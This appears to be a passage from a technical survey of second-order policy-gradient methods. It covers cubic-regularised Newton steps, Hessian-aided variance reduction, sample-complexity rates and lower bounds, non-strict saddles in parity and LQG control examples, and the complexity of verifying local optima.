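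### A step from the matching-task saddle

At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero and H has an eigenvalue of 1/8 along (1, 1). For a displacement of length t in that direction, the cubic model is

m = t²/16 − (M/6)t³

Its derivative, t/8 − (M/2)t², is zero at t = 1/(4M), where the predicted gain is 1/(768M²). The task has ρ = ¼. With M = ¼, the step has length 1 and a predicted gain of 0.021. It leads to a = b = 0.707, where J is 0.558, so the actual gain is 0.058. The opposite step, to a = b = −0.707, gives the same gain, and the method can take either. If the method continues with exact derivatives, J reaches 0.720 after the second step and 0.947 after the sixth.

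In a large problem, a solver finds h by gradient ascent on m, using only Hessian-vector products. At the exact saddle, this inner ascent has the same difficulty as ordinary ascent, because the gradient of m is zero at δ = 0. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points for Policy Optimization* uses a solver from earlier optimisation work that avoids this by adding a small random vector to the gradient. In the matching task with M = ¼ and an inner step size of 0.2, a perturbation of 0.001 along (1, 1) grows to 95% of the full step in about 300 inner updates. These updates all reuse the trajectories that supplied the Hessian estimate, so they need no new ones.

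Cubic steps can also cross some plateaus quickly. Where the curvature is negligible, the step that maximises m has length √(2‖∇J‖/M), which shrinks much more slowly than the gradient. In the one-choice task with J = σ(θ) and M = ρ = 1/8, the first step from θ = −10 is 0.027, about 600 times as long as a gradient ascent step with step size 1. With exact derivatives, the method needs about 70 steps to reach θ = 0, compared with 22,000 for gradient ascent. Estimating the derivatives from samples removes most of this advantage, because the gradient and Hessian estimates are both zero until a run picks the right action.

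### The first policy versions

A sampled version replaces ∇J and H with averages over batches of trajectories. *Stochastic Cubic Regularization for Fast Nonconvex Optimization* (2017) had already proved that this works for general objectives if the gradient error is of order ε and the Hessian error is of order √(ρε). The gradient needs larger batches than the Hessian, with on the order of ε⁻² samples each, so the ε^(−3/2) updates use on the order of ε⁻³·⁵ samples in total.

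In 2022, Wang, Wang and Zheng's *Stochastic Cubic-Regularized Policy Gradient Method* applied the method to policy optimisation and obtained the same order, up to logarithmic factors. According to Khorasani and colleagues, the paper's gradient estimates reuse trajectories from earlier policies, so its proof has to assume that the importance weights have bounded variance.

Maniyar and colleagues avoid that assumption by drawing fresh trajectories for every update. They worked at the same time as Wang's group and published their conference version in 2024. They require only bounded rewards and a policy whose log-probabilities have bounded, smoothly changing derivatives. Their CR-PN algorithm maximises the cubic model exactly, while ACR-PN uses the approximate solver and Hessian-vector products. Both take order ε⁻¹·⁵ updates and order ε⁻³·⁵ trajectories. Maniyar and colleagues present this trajectory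 count as an improvement on the ε⁻⁴·⁵ that Yang and colleagues give for REINFORCE, but Yang and colleagues' proof does not support the ε⁻⁴·⁵ rate.

Maniyar and colleagues' theorem for CR-PN bounds the expected gradient norm by 25ε and the expected λmax by 7√(ρε), where ρ comes from their own formula. The bound on expected λmax does not rule out saddles in individual runs, because positive and negative values can cancel in the average. For example, if half the runs ended at saddles with λmax = 0.1 and the other half near peaks with λmax = −0.1, the average would be zero. Their separate high-probability theorem does not allow this cancellation.

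### Estimating a change in the gradient

The large gradient batches are wasteful because the gradient changes little between one update and the next. Variance-reduced methods estimate it accurately once, then add estimates of each later change:

new estimate = old estimate + estimate of ∇J(θ′) − ∇J(θ)

In supervised learning, an algorithm can evaluate both gradients on the same examples, so most of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the data, so runs from θ′ give a biased estimate of the gradient at θ. In the one-choice task, the gradient falls by 0.053 between θ = 0 and θ′ = 1. Evaluating both gradients on runs from θ′ = 1 gives an average fall of 0.169, more than three times the true value. Paczolay and colleagues suspect that a similar oversight affects the published proof that VRMPO achieves a sample complexity of order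 ε⁻³ without importance weights or second derivatives.

Importance weights correct the bias by multiplying each run's contribution by the ratio of its probability under θ to its probability under θ′. This ratio is a product with one factor per action, so its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if the runs come from a policy that picks each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the other policy picks them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the variance of the weight is 1.7 after 100 choices, 144 after 500 and about 21,000 after 1,000.

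Shen and colleagues found a way to avoid the weights. The change in the gradient is the integral of the Hessian along the segment between the two policies, applied to the displacement:

∇J(θ′) − ∇J(θ) = ∫₀¹ H(θ + s(θ′ − θ)) (θ′ − θ) ds

The algorithm estimates the right-hand side by drawing s uniformly between 0 and 1, running the policy with parameters θ + s(θ′ − θ), and computing one Hessian-vector product from that run. The algorithm runs the same policy whose Hessian it estimates, so no correction is necessary. The error is proportional to the distance between θ and θ′, so short steps need few runs.

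HAPG was the first algorithm to reduce the number of trajectories needed to find an ε-FOSP from order ε⁻⁴ to order ε⁻³. Later first-order methods, including the one in *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods*, combine the same kind of correction with momentum, a running average of past gradient estimates.

HAPG uses curvature only to estimate the gradient. Each update moves a fixed distance along that estimate, and the theorem gives no guarantee about λmax. In the matching task with rewards of 0 and −1 and no baseline, HAPG started at a = b = 0 stays on the line b = −a. Every gradient estimate lies along this line, and so does every Hessian-vector product, because HAPG applies the Hessian only to its last move. HAPG therefore never measures the upward curvature along (1, 1). A cubic step computed from the same data can leave the line when the gradient estimate is small, because its solver also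 applies the Hessian to other directions.

### Combining cubic steps with gradient corrections

In January 2023, Liu, Xie and colleagues took an intermediate approach in *Stochastic Dimension-reduced Second-order Methods for Policy Optimization*, combining the gradient corrections of HAPG with a second-order step. They proved a bound of order ε⁻³. Their algorithm, DVR-SOPO, looks for its step only in the plane spanned by the current gradient estimate and the previous move, so finding the step takes little computation. The guarantee on curvature covers only the directions in that plane. If a run with exact derivatives approaches the matching-task saddle along b = −a, both vectors lie along (1, −1), where J curves downward, so the saddle passes a curvature test restricted to those directions.

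Khorasani and colleagues posted VR-SCP in 2023 and presented it at the UAI conference in 2025. It maximises the cubic model over all directions, with M = 4ρ, and repeats the following steps:

1. At regular intervals, estimate the gradient from a large batch. Otherwise, update the previous estimate with Hessian-vector products at evenly spaced points on the last segment.
2. Draw a separate batch at the current policy for the Hessian estimate.
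3. Maximise the cubic model approximately and take the step if the predicted gain exceeds ε^(3/2)/(6√ρ). Otherwise, solve the model more accurately, take one last step and stop.

The squared error of a single Hessian-vector product is proportional to ‖h‖², so the number of points on the segment is too, and longer steps use more trajectories. HAPG instead moves a distance of order ε at every update. VR-SCP needs a large gradient batch only about once every ε^(−1/2) updates, which reduces the total number of trajectories from order ε⁻³·⁵ to order ε⁻³, apart from logarithmic factors. Khorasani and colleagues describe VR-SCP as the first algorithm to reach an ε-SOSP at this rate without importance weights.

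In July 2025 Sun and colleagues posted VR-CR-PN, which has the same structure as VR-SCP and the same order of sample complexity. They describe ε⁻³·⁵ as the previous best and their method as the first to combine Hessian-aided variance reduction with second-order policy optimisation. VR-SCP had already improved on that rate and combined the two techniques about two years earlier. DVR-SOPO had also combined them, though with a weaker guarantee. VR-CR-PN's Hessian estimator is new, and its bound does not grow with the length of a run.

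| Algorithm | Year posted or published | How it estimates the gradient | What the theorem guarantees | Order of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPG | 2019 | Hessian-vector products at random points | ε-FOSP | ε⁻³ |
| Wang, Wang and Zheng | 2022 | importance weights | ε-SOSP | ε⁻³·⁵ |
| DVR-SOPO | 2023 | HAPG's corrections | ε-FOSP, with a curvature bound in one plane | ε⁻³ |
| CR-PN and ACR-PN | 2023 | new batch at every update | ε-SOSP | ε⁻³·⁵ |
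| VR-SCP | 2023 | Hessian-vector products at evenly spaced points | ε-SOSP | ε⁻³ |
| VR-CR-PN | 2025 | Hessian-vector products at random points | ε-SOSP | ε⁻³ |

VR-SCP and VR-CR-PN also differ in where they evaluate the Hessian. VR-CR-PN draws random points, so its estimate of the change in the gradient is unbiased for the truncated return. HAPG also draws random points, and *Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient with Hessian-aided Momentum Variance Reduction* later adapted its estimator. VR-SCP uses evenly spaced points, which introduce a small bias. On the first cubic step in the matching task, from the saddle to a = b = 0.707, the gradient norm rises from 0 to 0.106. With exact Hessians, VR-SCP's formula gives 0.125 for one point, 0.118 for two and 0.109 for ten. VR-SCP's proof accounts for this bias by using enough points.

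The theorem for VR-CR-PN assumes that the algorithm finds the exact maximiser of the cubic model at every update. This assumption lets the algorithm stop as soon as ‖h‖ is at most ½√(ε/ρ). The penalty is M = 30ρ, so the short-step argument bounds λmax by 16ρ‖h‖, which is at most 8√(ρε) when the algorithm stops. Error in the Hessian estimate can add √(ρε), which gives the theorem's bound of 9√(ρε). VR-SCP allows an approximate maximiser, which is more realistic for a neural network.

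Both theorems require a penalty M based on a valid ρ. For γ = 0.99, Sun and colleagues' formula gives ρ = 8 million, which makes M 240 million. Even at a saddle with curvature 1/8, the first step would have length 1/(4M), or about 10⁻⁹. Khorasani and colleagues instead tuned ρ in their experiments and chose 50 or 200. These values allow useful steps, but if the true ρ is larger than M, the cubic model can predict an increase in J when J actually falls.

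## How many trajectories are needed, and can the rates be improved?

Collecting trajectories usually takes more resources than any other part of policy optimisation, so theorists compare algorithms by how fast the number of trajectories grows as the tolerance ε shrinks. Halving ε multiplies that number by 16 for an algorithm that needs order ε⁻⁴ trajectories, and by 8 for one that needs order ε⁻³.

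### Published rates

The table ignores logarithmic factors. A "smooth policy" is one whose log-probabilities have bounded derivatives up to the order that the proof uses.

| Algorithm or analysis | Target | Order in ε | Unit counted | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | ε-FOSP | ε⁻⁴ | trajectories | bounded rewards, smooth policy |
| SVRPG | ε-FOSP | ε^(−10/3) | trajectories | importance weights with bounded variance |
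| SRVR-PG, STORM-PG, PAGE-PG | ε-FOSP | ε⁻³ | trajectories | importance weights with bounded variance |
| HAPG, SHARP | ε-FOSP | ε⁻³ | trajectories | smooth policy |
| DEF-PG | ε-FOSP | ε⁻³ | trajectories | bounded log-probability gradients |
| Zhang and colleagues | ε-SOSP | ε⁻⁹ | updates | rewards of one sign, Fisher condition |
| Mu and Klabjan, truncated runs | ε-SOSP | ε⁻⁶·⁵ | updates, one trajectory each | noise condition |
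| Mu and Klabjan, learned critic | ε-SOSP | ε⁻¹⁴·⁵ | critic steps | noise condition, exact critic features |
| Yang and colleagues, REINFORCE | ε-SOSP | ε⁻⁴·⁵ (flawed proof) | updates, one trajectory each | quantitative strict-saddle condition |
| Wang, Wang and Zheng | ε-SOSP | ε⁻³·⁵ | trajectories | importance weights with bounded variance |
| CR-PN, ACR-PN | ε-SOSP | ε⁻³·⁵ | trajectories | smooth policy |
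| VR-SCP, VR-CR-PN | ε-SOSP | ε⁻³ | trajectories | smooth policy |

Paczolay and colleagues survey the first-order results and add DEF-PG. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient with Second-Order Information* (2022) introduces SHARP, which corrects its gradient estimate with Hessian-vector products, as HAPG does. SHARP needs only a constant number of trajectories per update, while HAPG needs order 1/ε.

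The number of trajectories needed to find an ε-SOSP has the same best order as the number needed to find an ε-FOSP. An algorithm that estimates curvature can therefore rule out steep saddles without a worse exponent, but the proven bounds for methods that rely on gradient noise have much worse exponents.

### Where the exponents come from

REINFORCE needs many updates, and each update needs many trajectories. Let D be the most that J can still rise from the starting point, ν² the variance of a gradient estimate from one trajectory, and b the number of trajectories per update. With step size 1/L, the ascent argument bounds the average squared gradient norm over K updates by

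2LD/K + ν²/b

Both terms equal ε²/2 when K = 4LD/ε² and b = 2ν²/ε², so the total number of trajectories is K · b = 8LDν²/ε⁴. One factor of 1/ε² comes from K, because each update gains little where the gradient is small, and the other comes from b, because the noise has to be averaged away.

Variance-reduced methods estimate the gradient accurately once every S updates and estimate only its changes in between. A change over a step of length s has an estimation variance proportional to s², and steps near an ε-FOSP have length of order ε. After S corrections with b′ trajectories each, the accumulated variance is of order Sε²/b′. Keeping it below ε² requires b′ of order S. The average cost per update is therefore of order

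ε⁻²/S + S

The average number of trajectories per update is smallest at S = 1/ε, where it is of order 1/ε. Over ε⁻² updates, the total is of order ε⁻³. At ε = 0.01, with all constants set to 1, REINFORCE uses 10,000 trajectories per update. The variance-reduced method uses 10,000 once every 100 updates and 100 for each correction, which averages about 200 per update.

Cubic steps also bring the total to order ε⁻³ trajectories. They need only ε^(−3/2) updates, but each step has length of order √ε, so the gradient changes more along it and each correction needs S/ε trajectories. The best choice is S = ε^(−1/2), which requires ε^(−3/2) trajectories per update. Corrections thus improve on the ε⁻³·⁵ of CR-PN, and Liu and colleagues report the same improvement for their method that searches for a step in a plane. Hessian estimates add only order ε⁻²·⁵ trajectories, because a Hessian error of √ε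 is small enough.

Constants reduce DEF-PG's advantage over REINFORCE. The theorem behind DEF-PG has explicit constants, and with L, D, ν and its own smoothness constant all equal to 1, it requires about 42 million trajectories at ε = 0.01. The formula for REINFORCE gives 800 million, which is 19 times as many. The exponents alone would give a factor of 100.

### Importance weights with infinite variance

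SVRPG, SRVR-PG, STORM-PG and PAGE-PG use importance weights to estimate the old and new gradients from the same trajectory. Their proofs assume that a single finite constant bounds the variance of these weights for every pair of policies.

Paczolay and colleagues give a one-step task in which this assumption fails. The action is Gaussian with a fixed mean, and the only parameter sets its standard deviation to e^θ. Suppose the trajectories come from a policy with standard deviation σₛ, and the target policy, whose gradient the algorithm wants, has standard deviation σₜ. The variance of the weight is

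σₛ² / (σₜ√(2σₛ² − σₜ²)) − 1

if σₜ is below √2·σₛ, and infinite otherwise.

The threshold follows from the tails of the two distributions. The second moment of the weight is the integral of the squared target density divided by the sampling density. At a distance x from the mean, this ratio is proportional to exp(x²/(2σₛ²) − x²/σₜ²), which shrinks with distance only if σₜ² < 2σₛ².

When the target's standard deviation is 1.1 times the sampler's, the variance is 0.023. It rises to 0.38 at 1.3 times and 2.6 at 1.4 times, and is infinite from about 1.414 times upward. That limit corresponds to a difference of only 0.35 in θ, whatever the two policies' values of θ are.

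A small sample may not show the problem. If the target's standard deviation is twice the sampler's, an action five sampler standard deviations from the mean has a weight of about 5,900. But fewer than one in a million sampled actions is that far out, so most batches contain no weight that large.

An algorithm that takes short steps compares only similar policies, whose weights have finite variance in this task. It therefore doesn't need the assumption to hold for every pair of policies, but the published proofs use that assumption to control the error.

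### Defensive sampling

DEF-PG avoids the problem by drawing trajectories from both policies, which is possible because the algorithm still has the old parameters. For each correction, it runs the new policy with probability α and the old one with probability 1 − α. It then weights the trajectory as if it came from the mixture:

weight for the new policy = p_new(τ) / (α·p_new(τ) + (1 − α)·p_old(τ))

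The weight for the old policy has p_old(τ) in the numerator instead. The denominator is at least α·p_new(τ), so the weight for the new policy never exceeds 1/α and its variance is at most (1 − α)/α. With α = ½, which minimises the bound in the theorem, both weights are at most 2 and their variances are at most 1. These bounds hold even for Gaussian policies whose ordinary weights have infinite variance.

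The ε⁻³ rate requires the correction to become more accurate as the policies get closer, so a bounded variance is not enough. Paczolay and colleagues prove that the correction meets this requirement. For example, with α = ½, log-probability gradients bounded by 1 and an average run of 100 steps, the weights for two policies at distance 0.01 have a variance of at most 0.0025.

The proof requires log-probability gradients that stay below a fixed bound for every action, a condition Gaussian policies generally violate. In the example above, the derivative of the log-probability is x²/σ² − 1, which grows without limit as x moves away from the mean. So although defensive sampling fixes the weights in the example, the theorem does not give the ε⁻³ rate for it.

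Earlier remedies had other drawbacks. According to the same survey, TSIVR-PG truncates gradients and reaches the ε⁻³ rate only for softmax policies, while a momentum method without importance weights or second derivatives needs ε⁻³·⁵.

### Lower bounds in general stochastic optimisation

Sun and colleagues write that their ε⁻³ rate matches "the theoretical lower bound under standard assumptions". Lower bounds of this order exist for general stochastic optimisation, in which an algorithm queries noisy derivatives of an unknown function. In *Second-Order Information in Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2020) prove the most relevant of these bounds for a class of algorithms that includes most existing methods.

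Their hard functions are chains of stages, and an algorithm has to complete each stage before its queries show the way to the next. Noise hides the slope of size ε, so each stage takes order ε⁻² queries. Completing a stage improves the objective by about ε times its length, and the total improvement is bounded, so shorter stages allow a longer chain. How short they can be depends on the assumptions:

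- If only the gradient is Lipschitz and the algorithm sees only gradients, a stage can have length of order ε. The chain has ε⁻² stages, which gives ε⁻⁴ queries.
- If the Hessian is Lipschitz too, the shortest length is of order √ε, which gives ε⁻³·⁵.
- If the algorithm also sees Hessian estimates with bounded variance, the length cannot shrink with ε, because hiding a sharper bend would take more noise than the bound allows. The chain has ε⁻¹ stages, which gives ε⁻³.

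With noise, third and higher derivatives do not improve the exponent further. Without noise, the best rate improves from ε⁻² with gradients alone to ε^(−3/2) with Hessians, and approaches ε⁻¹ as higher derivatives are added.

Arjevani and colleagues prove that finding a second-order point with gradient tolerance ε_g and curvature tolerance ε_h takes at least order ε_g⁻³ + ε_h⁻⁵ queries. A curvature step improves the objective by order ε_h³, so the chain can have order ε_h⁻³ stages. Detecting curvature ε_h in noisy Hessians takes order ε_h⁻² queries per stage, which gives the ε_h⁻⁵ term. With the usual coupling, ε_g = ε and ε_h is of order √ε, so the curvature term is of order ε⁻²·⁵ and the gradient term, ε⁻³, dominates.

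They also give an algorithm that matches this rate for coupled tolerances, using gradients and Hessian-vector products from a new sample at every query. The algorithm requires only unbiased estimates with bounded errors, which trajectories provide for the truncated return of a smooth policy. An ε⁻³ rate for policies therefore appears to follow from this 2020 result, three years before VR-SCP, though only with a success probability of 5/8. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points for Policy Optimization* proves the rate for VR-SCP with any chosen success probability.

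### Lower bounds for policies

An upper bound for general functions also applies to expected returns, but a lower bound need not. The hard functions used to prove the lower bound might not be the expected return of any ordinary task. A policy optimiser also has information that is unavailable in the general model. It observes states and actions, and it can calculate how likely any other policy would have been to take the same actions.

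This information can greatly reduce the number of trajectories needed. In the matching task, an agent that sees its choices and rewards knows J exactly for every θ once it has observed all four combinations of choices. If it makes each of the two choices by flipping a fair coin, this takes about eight runs on average, however small ε is. More generally, if there are finitely many states and actions and the runs cover them well, the agent can estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from order ε⁻² trajectories, then calculate every policy's gradient to within order ε without further data. A lower bound of ε⁻³ for policy optimisation would therefore need tasks that grow as ε shrinks, or limits on what the agent can observe.

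Paczolay and colleagues restrict what the learner observes. In their black-box model, the learner selects parameters θ and receives the rewards and log-probability gradients of a run, but not the states, actions or probabilities. The reward may also depend directly on θ, which a normal environment does not allow. They prove that finding an ε-FOSP in this model takes order ε⁻⁴ runs if each run gives feedback on one policy, and order ε⁻³ if a run can give feedback on two policies with shared randomness.

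The proof rewrites a general optimisation problem as a policy problem. The function to optimise, F(θ), is the average of f(θ, Z) over a random Z. The policy draws an action from a Gaussian with mean f(θ, Z) and variance 1. The first reward is the action minus that mean, which is the noise ξ. The log-probability gradient is ξ∇f(θ, Z), so dividing it by the reward gives the noisy gradient ∇f(θ, Z). A second reward of F(θ)/γ, one step later, makes the expected return equal to F(θ). Any algorithm that solved these policy problems faster would therefore also beat the known bound for general optimisation.

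The second reward depends on the parameters themselves, so the construction is not a standard Markov decision process. Paczolay and colleagues say that their bounds do not apply directly to the usual setting and that the question remains open there. The model also excludes the Hessian estimates that VR-CR-PN uses. The ε⁻³ rate is the best known for smooth policies in general. The related lower bounds make it plausible that this rate is optimal, but nobody has proved this for ordinary policy optimisation.

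### Reusing samples

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues asked how much an algorithm gains if it can save a random sample and later evaluate its derivatives at new points. An AI research system carried out nearly all of the work. For general stochastic optimisation, they prove that the best total number of gradient and Hessian evaluations is of order

ε_g⁻³ + ε_h⁻³

up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds even if the algorithm reuses every sample as often as it likes.

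Reuse reduces the number of trajectories needed to meet a strict curvature tolerance. If both tolerances are 0.01 and all constants are 1, the curvature term falls from 10¹⁰ to 10⁶. With the usual coupling between the tolerances, however, the ε⁻³ term was already larger than the curvature term, so reuse does not improve the rate for an ε-SOSP.

The theorem assumes that samples come from a fixed distribution and that each sample's loss has Lipschitz derivatives. Trajectories violate the first assumption because their distribution changes with the policy. Fixing a simulator's random numbers does not solve the problem when actions are discrete. If the agent picks option 1 whenever a fixed random number u is below σ(θ), the reward for that u jumps at one value of θ and has zero slope everywhere else, so averaging the slopes over u does not give ∇J.

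### What the exponents hide

For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and all reward and smoothness constants equal to 1, the formulas of Sun and colleagues give the following values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Trajectories in each large batch, before logarithmic factors | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| The same for a 5% failure probability, with logarithmic factors | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Updates | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Updates between large batches | about 140 |
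| Trajectories in all large batches together | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Guaranteed bound on the gradient norm | 0.06 |
| Guaranteed bound on λmax | about 2,500 |

By comparison, ε⁻³ is one million. The theorem for VR-SCP requires a batch about 7.5 times as large before logarithmic factors.

Most of the excess comes from the horizon. The size of a large batch grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000, as much as reducing ε a hundredfold. First-order methods have the same problem. The theorem for DEF-PG requires about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ trajectories for each point by which the return could still rise. For REINFORCE, Paczolay and colleagues derive a bound of order ε⁻⁴/(1 − γ)⁶ if L grows no faster than 1/(1 − γ)².

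With this many trajectories, the curvature guarantee is also too weak to exclude the matching-task saddle. Excluding it with the same constants would require ε below about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹, which at the ε⁻³ rate would multiply the number of trajectories by about 7 × 10²⁵.

These values are sufficient in the worst case and do not predict how many trajectories a particular task needs.

A lower-order term can dominate at a realistic tolerance. *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (He and Zhou, 2025) studies training with differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one user's data barely affects the final policy. Finding an ε-FOSP takes the usual order ε⁻⁴ trajectories plus an additional order √d·ε⁻³ for privacy, where d is the number of parameters and the privacy level is fixed. For a network with a million parameters and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the usual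 term is 10⁸ and the privacy term is 10⁹. The privacy term is smaller only when ε is below 0.001.

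## Is a second-order stationary point a local maximum, and is that enough?

Zhang et al. and Yang et al. justify the second-order test by claiming that if every saddle point of J is strict, then every exact SOSP is a local maximum. Jin et al. make the equivalent claim for minimisation. The claim is correct except for minima without upward curvature.

The premise that both policy papers assume is weak. Yang and colleagues say that the second-order criterion rules out saddles because their Hessians are indefinite, and minima because their Hessians are positive definite. This overlooks non-strict saddles, and a small extension of the matching task produces one.

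### Three choices and a parity reward

Suppose the agent makes three binary choices, each without sight of the others, and picks option 1 with probabilities σ(a), σ(b) and σ(c). It earns 1 if it picks option 1 an odd number of times and 0 otherwise. Score option 1 as +1 and option 2 as −1. The average score of the first choice is then t(a), where t(x) = tanh(x/2). The agent earns the reward exactly when the product of the three scores is +1, so

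J(a, b, c) = ½ + ½·t(a)t(b)t(c)

If any one choice is a fair coin toss, the agent earns the reward half the time whatever it does with the other two. In the matching task, changing both parameters together was enough to escape the coin-tossing policy, but here changing any two leaves the third choice a fair coin toss, so the expected reward doesn't change. The gradient and the Hessian are therefore both zero at a = b = c = 0, and the uniform policy is an exact SOSP.

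The point a = b = c = 0 is not a local maximum. Near zero, t(x) is about x/2, so the return J is about ½ + abc/16. If all three parameters equal x, J rises by about x³/16 for positive x and falls by the same amount for negative x.

The gradient also vanishes wherever exactly two of the parameters are zero. At (a, 0, 0) with a ≠ 0, the Hessian has eigenvalues of ±t(a)/8, so these points are strict saddles. Three lines of strict saddles cross at the uniform policy.

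Gradient ascent takes much longer to leave this point than to leave a strict saddle, where the displacement grows by a constant factor per update. In the parity task, the slope for each parameter is about x²/16, so with a step size of 1, a parameter takes about 16/x updates to grow from a small value x to 1. The table gives the number of updates that exact gradient ascent needs to bring every parameter to 1.

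| Task | From 0.01 in each parameter | From 0.001 in each parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Two choices (matching) | about 40 | about 60 |
| Three choices (parity) | about 1,600 | about 16,000 |
| Four choices (parity) | about 160,000 | about 16 million |

Sampling noise can start the escape. With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE estimates at the uniform policy have a variance of 1/8 in every direction, so the noise condition holds. But the escape proofs also rely on exponential growth away from the saddle, which does not occur here. With a step size of 0.01, random movement has to bring the parameters to about 0.3 before the gradient outweighs the noise. By a rough calculation, the escape takes on the order of 10,000 updates, compared with about 1,850 for the matching task.

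Curvature helps near the uniform policy but not at it. The exact cubic-regularised Newton method stops there because the gradient and Hessian produce a step of zero. Started with each parameter at 0.01, the same method with exact derivatives and M = ¼ reaches 1 in about eight steps. An algorithm with a tolerance may never take those steps, because with ρ = ¼ the starting point passes both tests for any ε above about 0.000011.

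A non-strict saddle, unlike a strict one, can attract a large share of starting points. Suppose the agent cannot tell the three steps apart and uses one parameter x for all of them. Then J = ½ + ½·t(x)³, which has a positive slope everywhere except at x = 0. Starting from x = −2, exact gradient ascent with a step size of 1 raises the return from 0.279 towards ½ but never gets past x = 0, even though J approaches 1 for large positive x. The same happens from every negative x, so random initialisation fails about half the time if positive and negative values are equally likely.

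### Unused memory in linear-quadratic Gaussian control

Non-strict saddles also occur in a standard engineering problem. Linear-quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control is the linear control problem with hidden state: the controller receives noisy measurements y of part of the system. It keeps a memory vector ξ and computes the control u from it:

dξ/dt = A_K ξ + B_K y, u = C_K ξ

The policy parameters are the three matrices A_K, B_K and C_K. The objective is a long-run average cost to be minimised, so downward curvature is the useful kind. A full-order controller has as many memory variables as the system has state variables.

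Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, proved that a stationary full-order controller is globally optimal if it is minimal. A minimal controller has no redundant memory, meaning that the measurements influence every part of its memory and every part influences the control. Any suboptimal stationary full-order controller must therefore have redundant memory.

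The simplest case is a controller that does nothing, with B_K = 0 and C_K = 0, for a system that is stable by itself. Changing B_K alone does not affect the cost because the control does not depend on the controller's memory, and changing C_K alone does not affect it because the memory stays at zero. Similarly, changing one parameter at the matching-task saddle does not affect the return. In a one-dimensional example, the cost is 0.5 for the controller that does nothing and about 0.485 for the best controller. If the unused memory decays at rate 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues of ±¼ and 0, so the saddle is strict.

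With two memory variables, the curvature can vanish altogether. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Escaping High-order Saddles in Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, give an example in which it depends on the function

G(s) = 5(2s − 1) / (108(2s² + 3s + 1))

Connecting an unused memory variable that decays at rate s gives curvatures of ±2|G(s)|. G(s) is zero only at s = 0.5. If both variables decay at that rate, the entire Hessian is zero and the do-nothing controller is a non-strict saddle. Changing one rate to 0.1 produces eigenvalues of ±0.056. The change does not affect the controller's behaviour or cost, because the memory is not connected to anything.

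The escape method of Zheng and colleagues uses this freedom. When the gradient becomes small, it does the following:

1. Check whether the controller is close to having redundant memory. If not, stop, because the controller is close to optimal.
2. Otherwise, remove the redundant memory and replace it with new, unconnected memory that has a random decay rate.
3. Add a small random displacement to all the parameters and continue gradient descent.

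If G is not zero everywhere, it has finitely many zeros, and a random rate avoids them with probability one. The new saddle is then strict, and the random displacement starts the escape. In an experiment that began close to the non-strict saddle of the example, combining the random rate and displacement led to a faster escape than plain gradient descent or either kind of randomness alone. The experiment covers one small system, and the paper calls the algorithm a prototype without a proven convergence rate. The paper also leaves open whether a stationary controller could be suboptimal when G is zero everywhere.

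Zheng and Tang (2026), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, settled that question. They proved that a function of this kind is zero everywhere exactly when the controller is globally optimal. They also proved that every local minimum of the full-order cost is a global minimum, so all suboptimal stationary points are saddles. Randomly replacing the unused memory makes any such saddle strict with probability one.

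The new curvature may be too small to be useful, even when the result holds with probability one. In the example above, a decay rate of 0.49 for both variables gives a strict saddle with a curvature of only about 0.0006. An approximate second-order test could easily accept this saddle.

A point where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues can be a global maximum rather than a saddle. Rescaling or mixing a controller's memory variables does not change its behaviour, so an optimal controller belongs to a continuous family of equally good ones. For a well-known two-dimensional system due to Doyle, the optimal controller has eight parameters, and the Hessian at that controller has four zero eigenvalues. Yang and colleagues assume that J is strongly concave around each maximum, which is false in such a problem even though the maximum is global.

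### The difficulty of checking local optimality

When the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, an algorithm could examine the higher derivatives, but not efficiently in every case. Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that checking whether a given point is a local minimum is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every problem unless P = NP.

*On the complexity of finding a local minimizer of a quadratic* (2020) reviews their argument. A symmetric matrix Q is copositive if xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every vector x with no negative entries, and testing for this property is NP-hard. Replacing each xᵢ in xᵀQx with yᵢ² gives a degree-four polynomial in y, which has a local minimum at the origin exactly when Q is copositive. All derivatives up to third order are zero there, so they can't be used to determine whether the origin is a local minimum.

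With two variables, it is easy to test whether a quartic form has a minimum at the origin. The function y₁⁴ + y₂⁴ − y₁²y₂² has one, but y₁⁴ + y₂⁴ − 3y₁²y₂² does not, because it is negative wherever y₁ = y₂ ≠ 0. With many variables, the known general methods can take exponential time.

The same construction works for policies that cannot see the full state. Suppose there are n possible observations and the agent has one logistic parameter yᵢ for observation i. In each run, the environment draws i and j at random, shows the agent i twice and then j twice, and pays −Qᵢⱼ times the product of its four choices, scored as +1 or −1. The expected return is

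J(y) = −(1/n²) · Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ t(yᵢ)² t(yⱼ)²

The uniform policy is a local maximum exactly when Q is copositive. Deciding whether a policy is locally optimal can therefore be NP-hard even when the runs have only four steps and the rewards are known exactly.

In *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) report that, for polynomials of any degree, checking whether a given point is an SOSP takes polynomial time, while checking whether it is a local minimum takes polynomial time up to degree three and is NP-hard from degree four. They also note that Murty and Kabadi's proof left open the possibility that only problems with enormous coefficients are hard, and that later work ruled this out.

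These results concern verifying a given point. An algorithm might still find a different point that is easy to verify, but deciding whether a polynomial of degree four has any local minimum is also NP-hard.

### What a third-order test adds

Anandkumar and Ge (2016), in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, show that one more derivative is manageable. Restated for maximisation, their third-order condition requires

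- a zero gradient
- no positive eigenvalue of the Hessian
- a zero third derivative along every direction in which the curvature is zero.

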